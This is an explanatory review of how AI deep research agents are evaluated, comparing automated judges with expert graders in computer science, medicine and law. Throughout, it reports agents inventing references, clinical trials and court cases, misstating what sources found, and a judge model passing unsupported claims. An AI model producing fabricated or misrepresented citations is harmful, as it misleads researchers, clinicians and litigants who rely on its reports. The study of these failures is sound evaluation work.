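A benchmark can rank systems correctly and still misjudge their reports because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. In this invented example, experts and a benchmark both mark reports by systems A and B out of 100:

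| Question | Experts on A | Experts on B | Benchmark on A | Benchmark on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 85 |
| 2 | 60 | 75 | 75 | 60 |
| 3 | 85 | 65 | 90 | 65 |
| 4 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 70 |
| Average | 75 | 70 | 75 | 70 |

The benchmark's averages are exactly right, but it prefers the wrong report on questions 1, 2 and 4.

Adding questions makes the average scores more reliable but doesn't make any single score more accurate. Suppose A's reports are always 5 points better and the benchmark's mark for each report is typically off by 10 points in either direction. On one question, A's report would score higher about 64% of the time. Over 100 questions, A would almost certainly have the higher average. But if the judge scores one system's reports too high on every question, as it may have done with Elicit's, more questions won't correct the ranking.

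*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found a similar pattern outside deep research. Five automated judges compared answers by nine systems, and their verdicts on single comparisons agreed only weakly with human votes (median kappa 0.217). Their rankings of the systems agreed better with the human ranking (median tau 0.667), and each was about as accurate as would be expected if the judge's errors on single comparisons were random. One judge's ranking reached a tau of only 0.167, so averaging over comparisons doesn't make every judge's ranking reliable.

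Part of the trouble is deciding what a report should contain. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) scored answers against lists of key facts. With fully automatic lists, the average tau on a single topic was 0.49. When people edited the lists and a model only checked the answers against them, it rose to 0.66. The paper still calls the method inadequate for examining individual answers. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which also generates such lists, found large variation on single topics and attributes it to the choice of facts, because both people and models disagree about which ones are essential.

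*DRBench Pro* (2026) found closer agreement on single reports. Three experts marked 72 reports by six agents for breadth, depth and overall quality, and tau between their average marks and the benchmark's metrics was between 0.70 and 0.75. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because averaging three experts' marks removes much of the individual taste in a single expert's ranking. The judge's instructions may also matter, since in *DEER* (2025) judges given expert-written guidance agreed most closely with the experts.

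### Scoring one quality at a time

Overall preferences are a poor test of a citation metric because an expert may prefer a report for its clear argument even if its citations are worse. To test the four metrics separately, the validation team had experts rate citations, relevance and coverage before they ranked the reports. Experts spent an average of 90 minutes on each set of three reports.

The team did this twice. First, the four computer scientists worked on 20 existing questions in or near their fields. Then all five experts wrote questions on topics they knew intimately, 25 in total. The table shows how often each of the benchmark's marks led to the same verdict as the experts' overall preference, and how often it led to the same verdict as their rating of that quality:

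| Benchmark's mark | Preference, existing questions (%) | Same quality, existing questions (%) | Preference, own questions (%) | Same quality, own questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 31.7 | 43.3 | 22.7 | 54.7 |
| Coverage | 25.0 | 58.3 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Citation precision | 53.3 | 50.0 | 49.3 | 50.7 |
| Citation recall | 43.3 | 63.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Overall score | 65.0 | 66.7 | 57.3 | 58.7 |

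Agreement on coverage changed most. The coverage score had a tau of 0.00 with overall preference on the existing questions, but 0.49 with the experts' ratings of coverage. Agreement on citation precision hardly changed. The first round had only 60 pairs and the second had 75, so each percentage could be off by more than ten points, but the improvement in coverage is too large to be noise.

The team concludes that pairwise preference is a reasonable standard for ranking systems but not for validating a metric. To validate a metric, people should rate the same quality that the judge rates, under the same instructions. Preference ranking is popular because it is simple, and some benchmark developers have compared their scores only with such rankings.

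People and automated judges can also favor an answer because it looks well sourced. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that people tended to prefer answers with more diverse citations, and that automated judges did so more strongly, by 5 to 7.5 percentage points. In the data it examined, the judges could not open the sources.

### Checking whether citations support claims

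The citation ratings were flawed because the experts and the judge didn't always rate the same sentences. The experts had chosen the claims they considered most central, while the judge had made its own selection. The team ran a second test in which both assessed the same claims.

For this test, 15 researchers with expertise in AI and language processing assessed 80 claims from the reports. They saw each claim with its citations and the accompanying excerpts. They were to mark a claim as fully supported only if the sources backed every part of it, and then say whether each citation supported the claim. They could skip claims outside their expertise but were discouraged from doing so.

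The researchers and the judge agreed on whether a claim was fully supported in 69% of cases, and on whether an individual citation backed its claim in 75%. In 85% of the disagreements over full support, the judge had rated a claim fully supported and the researcher had not.

If each of the 80 claims received one verdict, the judge and the researchers disagreed on about 25. The judge was more lenient on about 21 of these and stricter on the other four, so it can have passed at most 76 claims as fully supported. The researchers therefore rejected more than a quarter of the claims it passed.

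Some of the disagreement came from Elicit, whose claims the researchers often found confusing. Excluding its claims raised agreement to 75% on full support and 81% on individual citations. The team infers that unclear writing caused much of the disagreement. That seems likely, but readers of such a report face the same unclear sentences, and Elicit's high citation scores don't reflect the problem.

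*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human assessors, who were trained and paid by the US standards institute NIST. They judged short, cited answers to web queries from 45 entries in a 2024 competition, not deep research reports. On 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage, GPT-4o and the assessors chose the same one of three labels 56% of the time. GPT-4o labelled 18% of the pairs "no support", while the assessors gave 35% that label, so GPT-4o was more lenient but not necessarily wrong.

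Thakur and colleagues then had another person reassess 537 pairs. This person agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.27) than with the original assessors (0.07). Both values are low, but they suggest that the assessors had overlooked some support. The 15 researchers may have done the same, although they knew the field and had been told to be strict. Without a third reader, we can't tell how many of the judge's 21 lenient verdicts were mistakes.

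There are also reasons to expect real leniency from the judge. A sentence in a literature report often makes several points, and a judge that finds most of them in the source may overlook that one is missing. Even fact-checking agents that search beyond the cited source sometimes do this, as Huang and colleagues found with DeepFact-Eval. Since the researchers and the judge both worked from excerpts, neither would have noticed a quotation that doesn't appear in the paper.

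### How much a grader should know

Agreement between the benchmark's marks and the experts' ratings, measured by tau, was lower for every metric on questions the experts had written themselves. It fell from 0.59 to 0.43 for citation recall and from 0.49 to 0.21 for coverage. The team concludes that the judge can approximate a researcher from a neighbouring area but not a specialist, who has firmer expectations about which evidence a claim needs.

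The evidence for this is mixed. Measured as a percentage, agreement on relevance and coverage was slightly higher on the experts' own questions. The second round also had different questions and one more grader, and it replaced Elicit with Falcon, an agent from the company FutureHouse. But removing Elicit should have raised agreement, so the drop in tau is slightly stronger evidence than it first appears.

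The team also showed experts 151 cases where their relevance verdicts had differed from the judge's, with the judge's reasoning where available. The experts insisted on their own verdict only 15–17% of the time. They more often switched to the judge's answer on questions near their field, and more often called the difference a matter of opinion on questions they had written. In the DeepFact audits, hidden test claims with known answers showed that most changes of mind were improvements. Relevance has no such answer key, so the experts here may have deferred to a confident explanation.

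The team recommends choosing graders to fit the purpose. Specialists should grade metrics that depend on detailed knowledge, preferably working on questions they wrote themselves. If the score is meant to predict what an ordinary researcher would think, people from neighbouring fields may be better graders, because specialists can have unusual standards.

Even with identical instructions, the five experts valued different things. One, whom the study calls FancyFox, tended to prefer the reports they rated highest for relevance and coverage. Another, WoolyCat, cared more about relevance and whether citations fully supported the claims. The experts also gave different weight to organisation and flow, which the benchmark doesn't score. The team thinks the experts genuinely disagree about what makes a good report. Five people are too few to show how common each view is, but if the team is right,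 no single score can match every expert's judgment.

A validation figure is hard to interpret without knowing who the graders were. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined 284 papers on long generated texts by hand, and more than 1,800 others with the help of a language model, and found that many didn't adequately report who judged the texts or exactly what was measured.

### Relying on a score for one report

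An automated score is more useful for choosing a tool than for deciding whether to accept a report. If one agent leads another by 20 points across 100 questions, researchers will probably prefer its reports on average, at least on similar questions. But a difference of a few points between two individual reports is weak evidence that the higher-scoring one is better.

The verdicts on individual claims are more useful than the overall score, as long as the reader treats passes and failures differently. In the test with 80 claims, the judge was stricter than the researcher only about four times, so the claims it rejects deserve attention first. A pass is weaker evidence, and for any claim that a decision depends on, the reader still has to open the cited paper, find the quotation and check that it supports the whole sentence. A report with a high coverage mark may also still leave out something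 important if all ten systems left it out.

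## Medical and scientific experts comparing reports from competing tools

Researchers can also compare tools by having specialists read the reports side by side. This removes the automated judge, but the result then depends on who sets up the comparison. *DeepER-Med* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which 11 biomedical researchers graded four tools on 100 questions. The winner was DeepER-Med, an agent that Wang and Wei's team had built, mostly at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

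### The DeepER-Med comparison

The 11 graders came from NIH, Johns Hopkins University and the University of Illinois, and they based the questions on their own research. Just over half the questions were about the biology of disease, and the rest were about patient care or applying laboratory findings in the clinic. They varied widely in difficulty, from what controls the production of a signalling protein by certain immune cells in the gut to how cell-free DNA differs from circulating tumour DNA, which could be answered from a textbook.

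In December 2025 the team put the questions to OpenAI's Deep Research, Google's AI Mode with Deep Search, and OpenEvidence, a service that answers medical questions from published evidence. DeepER-Med ran on two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro. It breaks a question into smaller ones and, for each, searches medical databases including PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. It then screens the results for relevance and quality and writes a short answer with a longer analysis. The software takes references directly from the databases instead of having a model write them, so the listed papers should all exist.

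The team removed the tools' names and put all the answers in the same template. The expert who had written a question then graded all four answers to it. Experts rated each answer's accuracy, the quality of its analysis and the relevance of its references as high, moderate or low. They also recorded whether it offered a new insight and scored its breadth from 1 to 5. Finally, they picked the best answer, or more than one if several were good.

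| Experts' verdict (100 questions) | DeepER-Med | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Highly accurate answer | 77 | 69 |
| High-quality analysis | 67 | 47 |
| Highly relevant references | 81 | 59 |
| Picked as best, alone or jointly | 60 | 43 |
| Picked as best alone | 27 | 19 |

DeepER-Med's lead is wide on references and analysis but narrow on accuracy. If one tool's success on a question were unrelated to the other's, chance alone would produce an accuracy gap of eight or more about one time in four. The gap would be stronger evidence if both tools mostly succeeded on the same questions, but the published totals don't show how often they did. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the wider gaps of 20 and 22.

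DeepER-Med did best, but it still fell short of high accuracy on 23 questions, and each rival did so on at least 31. The experts complained that the rivals often gave broad explanations or superficial summaries, and sometimes invented citations. DeepER-Med sometimes listed several relevant studies without explaining how they fitted together, and it could give a much-cited older study more weight than newer findings.

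Several features of the design could have helped DeepER-Med. The team modelled the common template on DeepER-Med's format, with PubMed identifiers and a source for every substantive claim. Answers that cited web pages or left some sentences uncited would fit that template badly. In the computer science study, reformatting may have hurt Elicit, according to the team that ran it.

The blinding may also have been imperfect, because DeepER-Med cited more literature per question than OpenAI's agent or OpenEvidence, and a grader who had seen its output before might have recognised it. The paper's authors include eye, brain tumour and kidney researchers, so some of the graders were probably co-authors with an interest in the result. There is no evidence that any grader guessed the tools or graded unfairly.

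Each question also had only one grader, so the results don't show whether experts would have disagreed, as they did in the computer science study. The grader had written the question, though, and so knew the subject.

The bias could carry over into later tests. The team turned the experts' preferred answers into reference answers for a benchmark, after the experts and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had checked them. Since the experts picked DeepER-Med's answers most often, many of the reference answers probably began as its output. Scoring a new agent against them will partly measure how closely its answers resemble DeepER-Med's.

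Wang and colleagues also tried their agent, DeepER-Med, on eight cancer cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists agree on treatment for individual patients. Three clinicians judged its conclusions consistent with the board's recommendations in every case but one, a man with advanced prostate cancer and a mutation in the NBN gene. They considered the evidence complete in only five cases, so in two the agent reached the board's conclusion despite missing relevant studies. The clinicians had chosen the cases and written the questions, and the team didn't run the rival tools on them, so this test can't show that DeepER-Med is better than they are.

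### Developers ranking their own tools

Elicit, the research assistant that experts rated fifth in the computer science study, came first in a study by its own vendor. *How we evaluated Elicit Reports* describes how the company paid 17 researchers with doctorates, in fields from neuroscience to engineering, to grade 29 Elicit reports and 120 from five rivals. The product versions listed suggest that the test took place in early 2025. The evaluators chose questions in their own fields and ran every tool themselves, so they knew which tool had written each report.

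Elicit's reports averaged 7.3 out of 10 for overall quality. Undermind, another literature search tool, scored 6.8, ChatGPT's agent 6.1, Ai2 Scholar QA 5.4, Perplexity's agent 4.6 and Google's 3.9. The evaluators also picked the five most important claims in each report and checked them. The leading tools had similar scores for accuracy, with Elicit at 4.3 out of 5 and both ChatGPT and Ai2 Scholar QA at 4.2. Undermind scored slightly higher than Elicit (4.0 against 3.8) on whether the citations supported those claims.

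The evaluators must therefore have preferred Elicit largely for other reasons. In their comments, they praised its tables, its use of academic papers instead of news articles and blogs, and the passages it quoted from its sources. These features help someone writing a literature review, but they don't make a report more accurate.

The accuracy check may also not have been sensitive enough to show differences between the tools. One evaluator's top five claims included the finding that healthcare organisations with supportive leadership, openness to change and adequate resources reported better use of evidence-based practice, which is so broad that it is hard to get badly wrong. Huang and colleagues found that specialists working alone miss many errors even in detailed claims.

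Elicit itself lists some of the study's weaknesses. The samples were small, with only 11 reports from Google's agent, and payment may have influenced the evaluators. The company also used the same people for several rounds, and they saw its reports improve over that time. If it made those improvements in response to their comments, it was fitting the product to their tastes. The evaluators' estimates of the time saved on a systematic review ranged from 0 to 960 hours, which suggests they understood the question in very different ways.

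The results look less persuasive next to those of the computer science study, in which the Allen Institute's Asta Scholar QA came first on a benchmark built largely at the institute. In Elicit's study, Elicit came first and the Allen Institute's Scholar QA tool came fourth of six. DeepER-Med also came first in its developers' test. These results could all be correct, because the questions, fields, versions and graders differed. But a buyer who read only one of the studies would choose a different tool depending on which study they read.

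Developers can get this result without cheating, because they build a tool around their own idea of a good report and then choose questions and criteria that reflect the same idea. They also have more chances to notice and fix their own tool's faults before the test, while they test rival products as they are. A fairer comparison would have an outside group choose the questions, run the tools in their original formats and recruit graders with no connection to any developer.

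### Ophthalmologists test four tools in their own specialty

Ong, Merle and colleagues (2025) came closer to that in *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*. They work at Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London, not for a developer, and they asked four tools to write a full review article on oculomics, the study of what the eye can reveal about the health of the rest of the body. In February 2025 they ran the deep research agents from Google (with Gemini 1.5 Pro), Perplexity and OpenAI (with o1 pro), and in March they ran Manus, a general-purpose agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7.

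Google's draft was well structured but lacked scientific depth. Perplexity's agent ran into technical problems, followed the instructions poorly and wrote an overview too general to be much use. Manus appeared to cite nearly 300 papers, but many were missing from its reference list, and most of the text was a short, superficial statement about each study. OpenAI's draft was the most convincing and the only one the team sent to outside readers for a structured review.

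OpenAI's tool may have had an advantage because the team used ChatGPT-4o to refine the prompt specifically for OpenAI's agent. Google's and Perplexity's tools might have produced better drafts with prompts adapted to them. The test is stronger evidence of the flaws in OpenAI's draft than of how the four tools rank.

Readers without expertise found that draft clear and struggled to tell it from a human-written review. The experts also thought it broadly sound, and one suggested that a mid-tier journal would probably accept it. But they found errors that none of the non-experts had noticed. The draft cited papers that didn't exist, some credited to real researchers, and slightly altered the titles of real papers. It described clinical trials that had never taken place and wrongly stated that no AI medical device for oculomics had regulatory approval.

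Several sections of the draft also made claims without citing anything, especially towards the end of longer versions, and the experts found no critical appraisal of the studies. In several places the agent had paraphrased an earlier review article instead of reading the original research. It couldn't get past journal paywalls, which would bias its evidence towards free papers.

Much of the result depended on the experts' help. With a loosely structured prompt, the agent included some of the landmark papers and missed others. The team then gave it a list of essential papers and encouraged it to look for more. The agent invented fewer references and relied less heavily on mainstream ideas, but it printed only a shortened reference list. The later prompts also specified an outline, so the reading list may not explain all of the improvement.

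The better drafts are limited evidence of how well the agent works for non-specialists. A specialist can supply a list of landmark papers, but someone who uses the agent because the field is unfamiliar usually can't. That reader is also the least likely to notice an invented trial. The main text describes the errors without counting them, so it doesn't show how often they occur or how much the reading list reduced them.

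### Real references and correct synthesis

Early tests of AI literature searches looked for invented references. In March 2023, Haman and Školník (2023) published a three-page article, *Using ChatGPT to conduct a literature review*. That September, Walters and Wilder (2023) reported in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* that, across 84 short literature reviews, 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 were fabricated, compared with 18% from GPT-4. Both models were tested as chatbots writing short papers, not as deep research agents.

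An agent that searches the web can look up a reference instead of composing one from memory, so it should do better on this test. But a report full of real references can still misstate what the papers found or give them too much or too little weight.

*Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a viewpoint article by three of the four oculomics authors and a colleague, describes an audit in which Keplinger and co-workers had five deep research agents write a review of the dermatology literature. It reports that about 95% of the references from OpenAI's agent led to identifiable papers and about 70% were completely correct, but more than half of the agent's cited statements contained an inaccuracy or misrepresented the source. In the reports from Google's and Perplexity's agents, roughly half the references had fake authors or titles.

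Someone who only looked up the references in OpenAI's report would have passed 95% of them. To find the errors in the report's statements, a reader has to open each paper and know the subject well enough to notice, for example, that the agent has taken a result out of context.

Checking that a cited paper exists doesn't establish that its findings are sound. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025), in *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess 217 studies that had been widely discussed online and were either retracted or otherwise suspect. They ran each request 30 times, and none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. This was a small chatbot model, so a deep research agent that searches for a paper's history may do better.

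Bencze, Sokolowski and colleagues (2025) measured omissions directly in *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*. On 6 May 2025, they gave ChatGPT's deep research tool and two human reviewers the same task of finding studies of AI in dental implant treatment. The reviewers found 23 eligible papers. ChatGPT returned 13, two of which didn't exist. The other 11 were real and relevant, and made up 48% of the eligible papers.

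Bencze and colleagues also report an accuracy of 88.7%, but this includes credit for every irrelevant paper that the agent left out, and most of the 124 papers in the manual search were irrelevant. An agent that selected nothing would have scored 81.5%. The share of relevant papers found may even be lower than 48%, because the article's topic-by-topic account lists 17 missed papers, not 12.

The missing papers affected what the agent wrote. It relied on a single study, with accuracy of up to about 89%, to assess whether AI can predict if an implant will fuse with the bone. It missed five papers on this topic, including a review in which the models' sensitivity (the share of true cases they detected) ranged from 67% to 95%. A reader of the agent's summary would see one fairly reassuring figure and not learn how much performance varied.

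An agent can also find all the relevant papers, describe each one correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose two small trials of a drug found a benefit and one large, careful trial found none. If the agent concludes that the drug works because two of the three trials were positive, every citation is accurate but the synthesis is wrong. Combining results properly means weighing studies by size and quality, as a meta-analysis is meant to do. Wong and colleagues report that Loke and co-workers tested several agents against a published review of myopia risk. The agents could identify suitable studies and extract much of the descriptive information, but none could do a genuine meta-analysis.

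Agents don't always fail in this way. Wong and colleagues had OpenAI's agent compile a table of new biomarkers that might predict how patients respond to cancer immunotherapy, which took it less than eight minutes. They checked every statement and citation against the original papers and found no errors. They present the table as an example of a successful run, and one table isn't enough to estimate how often the agent succeeds.

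### Evidence on newer models

None of the expert comparisons described here tested a model released in 2026. The oculomics and dental tests used products from the first half of 2025, and the DeepER-Med team queried competing tools in December 2025. *Evaluation of AI Citation Accuracy in Anterior Segment Research* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and three other models on supplying references for 35 textbook paragraphs on eye disease, not on writing reports.

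In March 2026, Wong and colleagues wrote that since early 2025 agents had become able to hold more text in memory, check their own work better and read figures. They also described the medical evidence as mostly proof-of-concept tests, with little from clinical use. Because the agents have changed, the older audits are a poor guide to which product is best now. Newer agents may well invent fewer references, but that wouldn't show that they interpret the papers correctly. Specialists would have to check this by reading the new reports against their sources, as the dermatology team did.

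## Lawyers grading AI legal research

Checking a medical citation mostly means finding the paper and comparing it with the report. A legal citation needs more checks because it refers to an authority, meaning a statute, regulation or court decision that binds people in a certain place at a certain time.

An authority cited in an AI research report may not exist. US lawyers cite a case by its name and by the volume and page where the decision begins, and a language model can get either part wrong. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas", cited to volume 995, page 348 of a series of federal decisions. The case that begins on that page is actually *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A report can also misdescribe a real authority by reversing what the court decided or by inventing a quotation from the judgment, as a Deloitte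 report to the Australian government did.

An authority may also have lost its force because a legislature repealed it or a higher court overruled it. Old law can stay in print for decades. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, point to a wage test in Vermont's unemployment code that covers only benefit years starting between January 1988 and March 1993. Someone could quote that provision word for word and still be wrong about current law. A statute may also be in force only in another jurisdiction. For example, a California statute doesn't bind a Texas court. Even a current, binding and correctly quoted authority may not support the claim the report cites it for.

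### Citations in Chinese legal research reports

In *LegalCiteTrust* (July 2026), Li, Xie and colleagues at universities and a research institute in Macau and Shenzhen tested full reports for most of these failures. They started with 13,622 Chinese legal research documents and kept the 72 that cited at least one case and at least five statutes or similar rules. They turned each document into a research question with an outline of subtopics and asked seven systems to write a full report. Because every system received the outline, the test doesn't show whether an agent would have spotted the legal issues without it.

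Two of the systems were deep research agents, one from the legal AI provider Deli and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Two were legal products, Deli's LegalAI and Alibaba's Farui. The other three were general models (GPT-5, DeepSeek and Qwen3.6 Plus) that wrote without search tools.

For each citation, software extracted the claim it was meant to support, looked up the source in legal databases and assigned three marks between 0 and 1:

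- **Existence:** A statute earned full marks if the law and the article both existed and were in force, and half marks if the law had expired or had not yet taken effect. A case earned 1 if the software found it and 0 if not.
- **Fidelity:** A language model compared the report's description with the source. Leaving out a key condition halved the mark, and contradicting the source reduced it to 0.
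- **Applicability:** The model judged whether the source supported the claim, with half marks for partial support or a conclusion that went too far.

The software multiplied each citation's three marks. A statute that is in force (1), but is described without a key condition (0.5) and only partly supports the claim (0.5), would score 0.25. A report's trust score is the average score of all its citations.

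This scheme misses some of the legal failures. It leaves out citations to foreign laws, so a report loses no marks for relying on a law from the wrong country. A case can earn the existence mark as long as the decision can be found, even if a higher court has overruled it.

Li and colleagues give an example of each failure from the two deep research agents. Deli's agent cited an official-sounding "Public Data Management Regulation" that matched nothing in the databases. Qwen's agent cited a real appeal judgment about a family property agreement but wrote that the court had treated the transfer of a land-use right as a gift. One party had argued this, and the court had rejected it.

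In another report, Qwen's agent claimed that the ordinary right to revoke a gift doesn't apply to property given in a divorce agreement. It cited Article 186 of China's Contract Law, which sets out that right and lists a few exceptions, none about divorce. China also repealed the Contract Law when its Civil Code took effect in January 2021, so the citation may have been out of date, depending on when the dispute arose.

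### Failure rates by system

The table gives the average marks for statutes. For cases, which could only earn 1 or 0 for existence, the averages convert into counts.

| System | Trust score | Statute citations | Existence | Fidelity | Applicability | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen deep research | 0.72 | 1,223 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 121 of 158 |
| Deli deep research | 0.81 | 797 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 20 of 22 |
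| Deli LegalAI | 0.80 | 564 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 5 of 8 |
| Farui | 0.91 | 360 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.96 | none cited |
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 175 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 of 1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.81 | 603 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 3 of 6 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.77 | 837 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 3 of 4 |

The statute marks include half marks, so they are not pass rates. Qwen's deep research agent lost 8% of the available existence marks on statutes, which means between 8% and 16% of those citations had something wrong with them. Cases were a bigger problem, as the software couldn't find 37 of the 158 the agent cited (23%). Some of the 37 may be real cases that the databases lack.

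The fidelity and applicability marks are too generous because a citation gets full marks when no comparison is possible. For example, the software couldn't find the case in GPT-5's only case citation, but the citation still scored 1 for both fidelity and applicability. If all 37 missing cases in the Qwen agent's reports were scored the same way, the agent's average fidelity on the cases the software found was about 0.74, not the published 0.80.

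Farui has the highest trust score and by far the lowest existence mark for statutes. This is possible because the trust score is averaged over reports and a report with no citations gets 1, so a few reports full of untraceable statutes would hardly lower the average. Farui's reports also covered less than half of the content required by the outlines, so its first place on trust is little evidence of its usefulness.

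At the other extreme, Qwen's deep research agent cited about 19 authorities per report and had the lowest trust score. Li and colleagues found that systems citing more authorities tended to have lower trust scores across nine systems and settings, although four of the nine were versions of one model. Adding citations doesn't by itself lower an average, so the extra citations must have been worse.

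An experiment with Qwen3.6 Plus suggests why. Without search tools, the model cited a total of four cases across all 72 reports. When the team gave it separate search tools for statutes and cases, it cited 146 cases, but the software couldn't find 29 of them. The reports contained far more legal support, but their trust score fell from 0.77 to 0.74. Adding web search halved the number of case citations and didn't improve the trust score.

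The team then had a model revise the reports written with both search tools. Trust rose from 0.74 to 0.81 when the feedback covered only missing authorities, and to 0.89 when it also included the fidelity and applicability verdicts. Some of that gain may be superficial, because the same checking process supplied the feedback and scored the result, and the revised reports cited only 74 cases. But the larger gain from full feedback makes sense, since deleting invented cases doesn't correct misreadings of real ones.

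### What the legal experts checked

Legal researchers from a partner organisation, which Li and colleagues don't name, helped write the labelling rules. One of them then labelled a sample of 837 automated judgments, but lawyers did not grade the reports themselves. The legal researchers had graduate legal training or equivalent and more than three years in the industry. They took part under an internal arrangement and were not paid per item.

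The expert and the automated check agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.82. They agreed 99% of the time on whether a statute existed but only 87% on whether a case existed, which is another reason to treat the count of missing cases as approximate.

A second expert independently labelled the statute citations in the sample. On fidelity, this expert agreed with the first 80% of the time, while the automated judge did so 88% of the time. On applicability, the two rates were about equal. The team had refined the rules and prompts with the first expert on pilot cases, which in effect fitted the judge to that expert's interpretations, so its higher agreement on fidelity doesn't show that it is better at law than the second expert. Li and colleagues say the figures measure agreement with their rules, not whether the labels are legally correct.

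### Automated detection of false citations

Liu and colleagues at Princeton tested software that looks for false citations in court documents, which depend on citations as deep research reports do. They had counted more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations.

Newer models still produce false case citations. Researchers gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as false if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the volume and page. The rate was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best GPT-4o models of mid-2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones, which take longer to check.

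To test detection, the team took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. Some citations pointed to cases that didn't exist, and others paired one case's name with another's volume and page. The team also changed page references, replaced words in quotations with synonyms, and misstated what courts had held. It added 300 statements of court holdings that language models had written for an earlier study.

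The checkers could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court decisions. GPT-5, running as an agent, caught 84.4% of the errors in the test set, but only 40.8% of its alarms were right, which means about 122 false alarms for every 100 real errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8, caught 62.8%, and 76.1% of its alarms were right, which means about 20 false alarms for every 100 real errors. In a brief with fewer errors, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

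GPT-5 caught 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Every checker did badly on page numbers, because free copies of decisions often lack the official page breaks, which come from commercial publishers. About a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

Missing data also caused false alarms. The test set included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash called 65.9% of them false, apparently because it assumed that a case missing from the database didn't exist. GPT-5 checked other sources more often and called 25% of them false. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription could quickly verify most of these citations. Liu and colleagues consider people without lawyers the most likely to rely on AI for drafting, and they usually don't have a subscription.

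Some of the alarms correctly flagged errors that nobody had planted. The original briefs contained more than ten mistakes by their human authors, including "Fuentes v. Shervin" for *Fuentes v. Shevin* and a quotation that read "so theoretical and broad" where the court had written "so abstract and sweeping". The team corrected its labels. The labels on the 300 statements of holdings needed more correction. The earlier study had called a statement sound if the model gave a consistent answer when asked twice. By that test 115 of the 300 were sound, but the Princeton team looked up the cases and found that only 42 were.

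### Lawyers and AI products on 200 questions

Sound citations don't guarantee a good answer. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians graded whole answers to 200 questions about US law. These were single questions with fairly short answers, not long research reports. Vals, a company that evaluates AI systems, collected the answers in the first three weeks of July 2025, when, to its knowledge, none of the legal products offered deep research.

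Six large law firms, including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss, helped write the questions and supplied reference answers with the sources they expected. Vals tested three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT. Lawyers from another US firm answered the same questions over two weeks, using any research tool except generative AI.

Vals removed details that would identify who or what had written each answer. At least two graders then scored every answer against the reference answer, and a third checked any score of zero. Accuracy made up 50% of the total, authority (whether the answer cited relevant and valid law) 40% and presentation 10%. Vals averaged the scores and didn't report how often the graders agreed.

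The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy, ChatGPT scored 80%, the legal products scored between 78% and 81%, and the lawyers, according to Alexi's press release, scored 71%. On authority, the legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on average, and all four products scored higher than the lawyers. Access to a legal database therefore seems to have improved the products' sources more than the accuracy of their answers.

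The lawyers did better on four of the ten question types. Vals links their advantage to understanding context, handling several jurisdictions and using judgment to combine sources. One question asked whether California law lets a buyer cancel a deal or claim triple damages if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognised these as securities terms and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80% because they treated the question as one about real estate or missed the right provisions.

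The lawyers lost many points because their answers were brief. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over nonprofit organisations, they described the basic rule but not its exceptions and scored 18%, while every AI product scored at least 80%. Overall, the lawyers received fewer zeros than the AI products but more partial marks. Vals suggests that lawyers write short, direct answers, which lose points when the reference answer has more elements. A client might prefer the short answer, so part of the gap may reflect the marking scheme rather than the lawyers' legal knowledge.

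Vals also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points on the questions they won. These margins can't describe the average of the four products, because they would imply an overall AI lead of about 21 points and the published lead is between 5 and 9. They may compare the lawyers with the best product on each question.

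The test was easier than real research in that each question specified where to search, for example "Search California primary law", so the products had little chance to rely on the wrong jurisdiction. One question named the wrong jurisdiction by mistake. The lawyers and three of the four products identified the error and applied the right law, but Vals dropped the question. On the 14 questions that involved several jurisdictions, scores were 14 points lower on average.

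The vendors' role may also have raised the AI scores. Vals let any vendor withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. Vals acknowledges that at least one tested company is its customer, and it doesn't say who funded the study.

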